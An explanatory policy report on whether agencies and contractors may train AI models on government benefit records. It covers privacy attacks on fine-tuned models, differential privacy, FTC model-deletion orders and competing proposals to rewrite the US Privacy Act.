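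In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tuned a model on medical conversations involving invented people and tried to recover their details. Given only a name, which is where many attackers would start, the attack's 50 best guesses included the right city for 16 per cent of people, the right email address for 16 per cent and the right birth date for 0.2 per cent. Email addresses often contain the person's name, so some of the correct ones were probably inferred from it. Knowing something about the person's situation could substantially improve the attack. For example, an employer contesting a benefit claim would know both the worker's name and its own version of why the job ended.

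### What differential privacy guarantees

An experiment can rule out only the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy limits what any attack could learn from the model by adding controlled randomness to training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, M the training procedure and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

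Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit, which Noor and colleagues set at 1 in 100,000. To train this way, the software caps how far any one example can shift the parameters at each step, then adds random noise to the combined shift.

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, and ignoring δ, any outcome of training is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with a claimant's record as without it. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that her record was in the training data can become at most 88 per cent sure. An attack that wrongly flags 1 per cent of records outside the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4 per cent of the records in it.

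This guarantee covers one record, and a claimant may have ten. It allows the probability to change by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4, for each record removed, so the limit for all ten is a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

| ε per record | Largest ratio for one record | Largest ratio for ten records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | About 485 million |
| 5 | 148 | About 5 × 10²¹ |

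To give this claimant the protection that ε = 2 seems to offer, the agency would have to set ε at 0.2 per record or treat all her files as a single unit. Either change usually makes the model less accurate, because training needs more noise relative to what the model can learn from each person.

Private training can resist known attacks far better than its formal guarantee suggests. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted secrets in 9,600 tests across the four models, even though some secrets appeared 50 times, which makes the guarantee practically meaningless for them. The noise was essential, because when the researchers capped each example's influence without adding noise, one model revealed every secret that appeared 50 times.

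However, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 per cent for one model and from about 87 to 74 per cent for another. An agency would have to weigh that loss, since a less accurate benefits model could also harm claimants.

### Checks before a model leaves a secure facility

Staff at secure research facilities review whatever researchers want to take out. In a table of results, staff can look for groups so small that a reader might identify someone in them. They can't check a model's parameters this way, so they have to test the model by attacking it.

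The audit by Stibbe and colleagues is a good guide to such a check. Staff should compare the model's performance on training records with its performance on similar records it has never seen, because a high score on the training records alone may reflect good prediction rather than memorisation. They should also run the test on a deliberately overtrained model to confirm that it can detect memorisation. Random labels give the clearest evidence, but a facility has to plan for them before training and may need to train a second model.

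Staff should try extraction attacks as well as membership inference. Noor and colleagues found that the membership attack they tested was little better than chance at predicting which planted secrets an attacker could extract. A model that passes every test could still fail against a stronger attack later, which is a reason to keep some models inside the facility and allow outsiders only to send them questions.

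The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of human genomic data, adopted a stricter approach. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on controlled-access data, and their parameters, as "data derivatives". Approved researchers may train such a model but may share it only with approved collaborators. They may not keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project.

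The NIH rule depends on where a model came from, so nobody has to prove that the model memorised anyone's data. The rule avoids both the European test for anonymous models and the American uncertainty over whether parameters can be a record. But it also stops researchers from freely sharing even a harmless model. NIH intended the rule to apply until it issued further guidance. Two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), it asked for ways to limit leakage without discouraging innovation. It has also sought comments on a proposed revision of its wider policy on genomic data.

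The rule binds researchers through the agreements they sign to get the data. A similar term in the benefits agency's contract would have settled in advance whether the contractor could keep its model.

### The order against Everalbum

Where no such term exists, a regulator or court may have to deal with a model after it has been trained. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data, a remedy known as model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

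Everalbum made a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021, the FTC alleged that the company had automatically turned on face recognition for most users, despite telling them that it would ask first. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that the FTC finalised by four votes to none, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads.

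The order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a legal advocacy group. Under that wording, the FTC does not have to show that a model memorised anyone's face. The company also had to file a compliance report after a year, and the FTC said it would publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

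Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction". According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had developed. A company that can keep its product may treat even a large fine as a cost of business.

The FTC had issued a similar order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that deceptively collected Facebook users' data, but the company had announced its closure the year before. Both orders dealt with businesses that misled consumers. They do not provide a remedy when a federal agency unlawfully hands over its records, and the Privacy Act does not expressly provide one either.

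### Extending model deletion to government data

*A 21st Century Privacy Act*, a proposal from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would have Congress fill that gap by requiring agencies and companies to delete government data that anyone had unlawfully collected, shared or used, and any model trained or tuned on them. A company could not keep the data by claiming not to know how the agency had obtained them.

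The proposal allows a narrow exception if the agency or company can prove that the unlawful data were incidental and made no material difference to the model. If deletion would cause immediate and serious harm by interrupting an essential public service, an independent body could allow a delay of up to 90 days. A federal judge could extend the delay once, for up to another 90 days. Individuals could sue for a court order and civil penalties, so a claimant could directly challenge the contractor's model.

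Vendors would get some protection. If an official uploaded unlawful data to a public chatbot that trains on everything its users enter, and the vendor did not know, a judge would consider the circumstances, because deleting the entire model over one upload might be excessive. If the government falsely certified that data were lawful and a contractor relied on that in good faith, the contractor might still have to delete a custom model but could seek redress. Companies receiving government data would agree in advance to obey any deletion order.

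The proposal goes too far in requiring deletion of a lawfully trained system merely because someone used it on unlawful data. Running a model on data doesn't change its parameters, so it would normally be enough to stop that use and delete the stored inputs and outputs. The proposal would also remove decisions that a model made with unlawful data. Unless the agency reviewed each case first, people entitled to benefits could lose them because of the agency's mistake.

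### Cost and shared base models

How much would be lost through deletion depends mainly on how the contractor built the model. If it used low-rank tuning, it could delete the separate tuning file and its copies without changing the base model, such as Meta's Llama, for other users. The contractor would lose its tuning work and the advantage it gained from the claims, which seems proportionate.

Deletion costs much more if the contractor mixed the claims into the training data of a general model that many customers use. Most of what the company would have to destroy might have nothing to do with the claims. The proposed exception would help only if the claims made no material difference, so it would not cover a company whose model improved noticeably from a small share of unlawful data. That company could limit its loss if it had saved a copy of the model before adding the claims and could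 retrain from that copy.

An order also has to cover later models built on the unlawful one. Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after further tuning to see which training passages each version reproduced. In the test with the longest prompts, on clinical guidelines, 87 per cent of the passages that either version reproduced were reproduced by both. The overlap was lower in most of the other tests, but a company can't rely on further tuning to remove what its model has memorised.

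### Proving that a model used the data

The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the standard of evidence for a deletion order remains unsettled. A claimant acting alone would often have a weak case. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the training records of a model that answers questions about patients' records. Their attack detected about 1.5 per cent of the training records. A positive result was only about 1.5 times as likely for a training record as for an outside one, so it would be unlikely to persuade a judge.

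An agency could make a much better case because it can test thousands of files together. In the same experiment, the model's average error was 1.96 on 10,000 training examples and 2.22 on 10,000 others. A gap that size across so many examples is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two groups might have differed in some other way. An agency could largely rule that out by withholding a random selection of files from the contractor and comparing the model's error on those files with its error on the files the agency sent.

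It could also plant invented claimants in the files and repeat their details often enough for the model to memorise them. Both methods require preparation before the transfer and access to the suspect model afterwards. A contract requiring the contractor to log its training data and submit to audits would be simpler, provided the contractor logged the data honestly.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from particular records. Current evidence doesn't support treating this as equivalent to deleting the model, though a company with an expensive shared model would prefer it.

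In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared an unlearning method called UnDial with differential privacy and with preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. They measured how often Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters leaked names. No method eliminated leakage, but differential privacy reduced it most strongly and consistently overall. Preference training worked much better on a larger model than on a small one.

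Unlearning is also hard to verify. The best comparison is a model retrained without the records, but producing one means doing the retraining that the company wanted to avoid. Without that comparison, a regulator can only try to extract the records from the adjusted model.

Even if the model perfectly unlearned names, diagnoses and phone numbers, the contractor would still benefit from the claims, because the model could draft decisions better than it could before training. Unlearning might one day be enough to protect claimants' private details. But stopping a company from profiting from records it had no right to use also requires removing that improvement, which for now means deleting the model or retraining it without the claims.

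## Competing proposals for changing the rules

Under current law, the benefits agency's contractor has a reasonable case for tuning a model on two million claim files, and claimants have no easy way to stop it from keeping the model. Some reformers want Congress to rewrite the Privacy Act so that every use of personal information needs an authorised purpose. Others want agencies to give researchers who build models controlled access to more records. The executive branch has mostly relied on existing law and put new limits into contracts.

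### Rewriting the Privacy Act around purposes

The Office of Congresswoman Trahan published a detailed plan for rewriting the Privacy Act in February 2026. The law would regulate any information that an agency could reasonably link to a person, however staff look it up, instead of the "system of records." The Act's duties would become stricter as an agency's purpose became more harmful or risky. That purpose would have to come from a statute, either expressly or by reasonable inference.

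Trahan's plan would stop presidents from adding an agency purpose by executive order, which the Act now allows. In May 2025, for example, the Department of Agriculture cited Trump's order on information silos among its legal authorities when it demanded states' records on everyone who had applied for or received food aid, including names and Social Security numbers. Under the plan, a president also could not make AI training an agency purpose by order.

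The plan would abolish the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions. Congress would instead list permitted purposes and specify for each whether an agency may collect, use, disclose or retain data. The list would include routine uses that had proved useful, such as sharing records to respond to a data breach.

None of this is a specific rule on training. Congress would still have to decide whether a law that creates a benefit implies permission to train a model on old claims, and whether such training is high-risk. The agency would not need claimants' consent if Congress considered the training low-risk, but Congress could require each claimant's express agreement if it considered the training high-risk.

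The plan also promotes technology that limits what agencies share. For example, to find people enrolled for food aid in two states at once, states convert names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into coded strings before comparing them. This works because matching only requires checking whether two strings are the same, but it would not work for tuning a model to draft decisions, because the model has to learn from what claimants wrote.

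Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey, with two other Democrats, introduced a narrower bill in March 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025* (2025). It was still in committee in June 2026, according to a page of the same name on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. The bill does not mention AI, but it would affect training. It would extend "system of records" to any group of records that an agency or someone acting for it maintains, and loosen the wording that limits when the Privacy Act covers contractors. The benefits contractor would then have trouble arguing that its copy of the claims falls outside the Act.

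The bill would also close two loopholes in the matching rules. Comparing claims with income estimates bought from a credit bureau would count as a match, and the Department of Health and Human Services would lose its exemption for fraud matches.

A change to the research exclusion could matter more for AI. At present, a research match is exempt if nobody may use the project's "specific data" to decide an individual's case. The bill would apply that test to the results of the match. If an agency matched claims with wage records to train a model to detect fraud, the model would arguably be a result of the match, so the match would not be exempt if officials used the model on individual claims.

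The bill keeps both exceptions that Trahan's staff would abolish. An agency could show a file to its own employees only for a purpose related to one in its published notice. A routine use would also have to be "appropriate and reasonably necessary for the efficient and effective conduct of the Government". The Office of Senator Wyden (2025) describes this requirement as narrowing the routine use exception, but an agency could easily argue that a model makes its work more efficient.

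In comments to Trahan in 2025, the privacy group EPIC proposed an explicit rule requiring agencies to get people's written consent before using their information to train an AI system. Agencies would generally ask for consent when they first collected the information. EPIC is concerned that users of the finished system can often retrieve training data and identify the people it describes. EPIC would narrow the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions but keep them.

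EPIC's rule might add one question to the form for new claims, but it would require the agency to contact every claimant behind the two million old claims. EPIC's comments do not address whether refusing could affect a claim.

Robert Gellman worked on the Privacy Act as a House staff member for 17 years and wanted to replace it with a law that could pass. *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* (Gellman, 2021), a report sponsored by the World Privacy Forum, contains a complete draft of a new law organised around agencies' activities. The draft would still allow many disclosures without consent. Gellman saw no simple way to define which disclosures are compatible with the original purpose, so the draft relies more on procedures that agencies must follow before they add a new disclosure. Trahan's staff drew heavily on this work.

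The other three proposals would treat the contractor's project differently.

| Proposal | Must claimants consent to the training? | Does the Act cover the contractor's copy of the files? | Could a court order deletion of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trahan plan | Only if Congress requires it for high-risk uses | No specific provision | Yes, the plan names this remedy |
| Wyden–Markey bill | Not if an exception applies | Probably | Possibly, under a general power to grant relief |
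| EPIC comments | Yes, in writing | No specific provision | Possibly, through broader injunctions |

### Opening more records under controlled access

Supporters of controlled access are instead concerned that researchers find government data too hard to use. In 2020, experts at Stanford University proposed a National Research Cloud that would give academics affordable computing power and data from agencies such as Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020).

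In *Building a National AI Research Resource*, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) turned the idea of shared data and computing into a detailed plan. They worried that AI research was moving into companies. In 2011, new AI PhDs were about as likely to join a university as a company, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into academia. They argued that shared resources would support basic research that companies cannot do alone and help government build and check its own AI systems.

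The plan would admit university faculty, their students and nonprofit researchers. Agencies would get subsidised computing for contributing valuable datasets they had not previously released. The subsidy would probably increase the supply of data, but it would also give agencies a reason to share records that is unrelated to why they collected them. Stanford also had an interest in the outcome. The white paper discloses that the university lobbied for the law that set up a task force on the project, and that its AI institute receives support from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies.

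That law, passed in January 2021, described the proposed resource as offering "publicly available" datasets, which would exclude identifiable benefit claims. Stanford HAI, the institute that first proposed the resource, says a later roadmap called for $2.6 billion over six years.

The National Secure Data Service is a much smaller project, but it deals with restricted records. A bipartisan commission proposed it in 2017 so that researchers could study whether government programmes work. In 2022 Congress authorised a five-year demonstration, according to *Legislation and Alignment* by NCSES, the statistics centre within the National Science Foundation (NSF) that manages the project. The statute, available on GovInfo, authorises $9 million a year from fiscal 2023 and calls for a plan to scale the project up if NSF's director judges it effective.

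The service was still a demonstration in spring 2026, when NCSES reported that its working group had 12 members from 11 federal statistical bodies. *The National Secure Data Service*, an NSF overview from March 2026, describes a virtual enclave where approved users work with restricted data. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such an environment and for an online portal for AI projects that need controlled access to federal data. NCSES considers the service to fulfil these parts of the plan.

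Those AI projects are limited because Congress authorised the service's demonstration only for statistical purposes, which rule out decisions about particular people. A researcher could train a model in the enclave to estimate how many claimants return to work, but training one to draft decisions on individual claims seems to fall outside the statute. Trahan's staff also support expanding the service, provided that its design protects privacy.

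### Relying on existing law and contracts

When unions sued over DOGE's access to Treasury records in 2025, the government argued that the Act's exceptions already allowed the access and sharing at issue. It said the need-to-know exception covered DOGE staff at the department. For records sent to other agencies, it relied on a routine use that Treasury had published in February 2020 to help find improper payments. Trahan's office describes these arguments as evidence that the exceptions are too broad.

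The Office of Management and Budget and the General Services Administration (GSA) have addressed AI training through purchasing rules. Their actions show how much the government can do without legislation, but do not mean that either agency opposes it.

Contracts are faster than legislation. GSA took just over seven months to move from its first draft clause to a clause in force, while the Wyden–Markey bill was still in committee after more than a year. Gellman recalls that a federal commission recommended many changes to the Privacy Act in 1977 and that none became law. Contracts can also be more precise. GSA's clause explicitly requires contractors to destroy tuned model weights, whereas under the Wyden–Markey bill a judge would have to decide whether a model is a record.

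Marwick and Chen (2025), in *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, also emphasize existing rules, though for different reasons. They told a House committee that DOGE's access already violated federal law, and asked it to make sure that federal AI systems follow procurement law and best practice. They warned that personal data DOGE staff had uploaded to models such as Grok and Llama might automatically have become training data. That would depend on where the models ran and on the vendors' terms.

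The main weakness of contracts is that the executive branch can change them without Congress. The government replaced its 2024 memo on buying AI in 2025. A contracting officer who can authorise extra uses of data can also undo the protection in an individual contract.

### Whether public benefit can replace consent

EPIC would bar agencies from training on people's information without their consent, whatever the benefit. Trahan's staff are more doubtful about consent. They cite the 1977 commission, which observed that people usually have no choice but to let organisations use records in decisions about them, so informed consent "means little" there. Their plan would therefore rely mainly on limits set by Congress. The Stanford plan and the data service rely instead on approved users and secure facilities.

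There is limited evidence on how asking people for consent would affect how well models work. The Dutch contest to predict births suggests that a model does not always need everyone's data, but a benefits model trained only on claimants who consent could work badly for groups that tend to refuse.

The evidence of benefit is also thin. Ho and colleagues quote economists who estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4, and perhaps $20, to society. Those figures cover innovation in general, so they don't show what opening benefit records would add. NSF's *The National Secure Data Service Demonstration Project builds steam in year 2* gives a more specific aim, helping to evaluate and improve public programmes. Linked records could plausibly help with that without anyone selling a model. Researchers in Colorado did tune a model on claims, but it saved staff no measurable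 time.

Opinion surveys could help show whether people accept this exchange, but only if the questions are about training. The 1979 survey that found wide support for matching was about checking welfare rolls. People who accept that may still object to a company building a product from their claims.

### Who may keep what a model learned

The Stanford plan deals with commercial use by restricting who may enter the secure facility. That would stop a company from applying for Medicare records directly. But many of the students who use the records would later work in industry, so the restriction works only if there is also a limit on which models they can take out.

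The Wyden–Markey bill relies on criminal law. Unlawfully disclosing a record for commercial advantage would become a felony, with up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The maximum fine today is $5,000. The change would deter an official from selling claim files, or a contractor's employee from passing them to another company. It is less likely to apply to a contractor that received the files lawfully, returned them and sold only a model trained on them, because prosecutors would have to show that the model disclosed someone's record.

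Trahan's staff suggest a new offence based on intent to commercialise data, partly because outside experts feared that companies would use records obtained by DOGE to train commercial models. They also suggest letting courts order the deletion of models. The Wyden–Markey bill would let a judge grant any appropriate relief, which might include deletion, but a claimant would still be suing the agency. If a contractor owned the model, the agency might be unable to obey a deletion order unless its contract gave it the right to have the model destroyed.

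EPIC's consent rule does not settle ownership. A claimant might be happy for her records to help the agency process claims faster but object to their use in a product for employers who contest claims. A single consent box for "AI training" would not let her accept one use and refuse the other, so the form would need to ask about each separately.

GSA's deletion terms address this question most directly. Congress could make deletion the default for every agency and require a public explanation for any exception.

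### Who should check compliance

Trahan's staff want Congress to do more of the oversight itself, through a new body or an expanded Government Accountability Office (GAO). They argue that watchdogs inside the executive branch are no longer independent, and point out that Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general within days of returning to office, without giving Congress the required notice. For high-risk uses, agencies would automatically send logs of activity on their systems to the new body. If enough affected people petitioned, the body could issue a non-binding opinion on whether an agency had correctly rated the risk of a purpose.

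The plan would replace Data Integrity Boards with a full-time chief privacy officer at each major agency, who would report to the agency's head. It quotes Gellman, who says that some boards merely circulate matching agreements for signature, and that each office approves the others' proposals so that its own will pass. GAO found in 2022 that most senior privacy officials had other main duties, and that only a quarter of the agencies it surveyed always started privacy assessments early enough to influence a system's design. EPIC also wants Congress to fund and staff agencies' privacy offices properly. A privacy officer who reports to the agency's head could still find it hard to oppose a project the head wants.

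EPIC and the senators also rely on the courts. The Wyden–Markey bill would allow damages for distress, which the Supreme Court ruled out in the case of the pilot Stanmore Cooper, and punitive damages for wilful violations. But Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, which the Supreme Court applied strictly in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In the Social Security case, nine appeals judges accepted that opening people's files to someone with no right to see them is such an injury. A claimant would have a harder argument if software had processed her file during training but no person had read it. Gellman's draft would avoid some of this difficulty by letting anyone file an administrative complaint that an agency was breaking the law.

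Automatic logs would have helped in the DOGE cases, where judges struggled to establish who had opened which records. They would also record an agency sending two million claims to a contractor, but not what the contractor did next on its own servers, where it would train a commercial model. Congress could require logs from contractors as well, but a company willing to break the rules could copy the files to a computer without logging.
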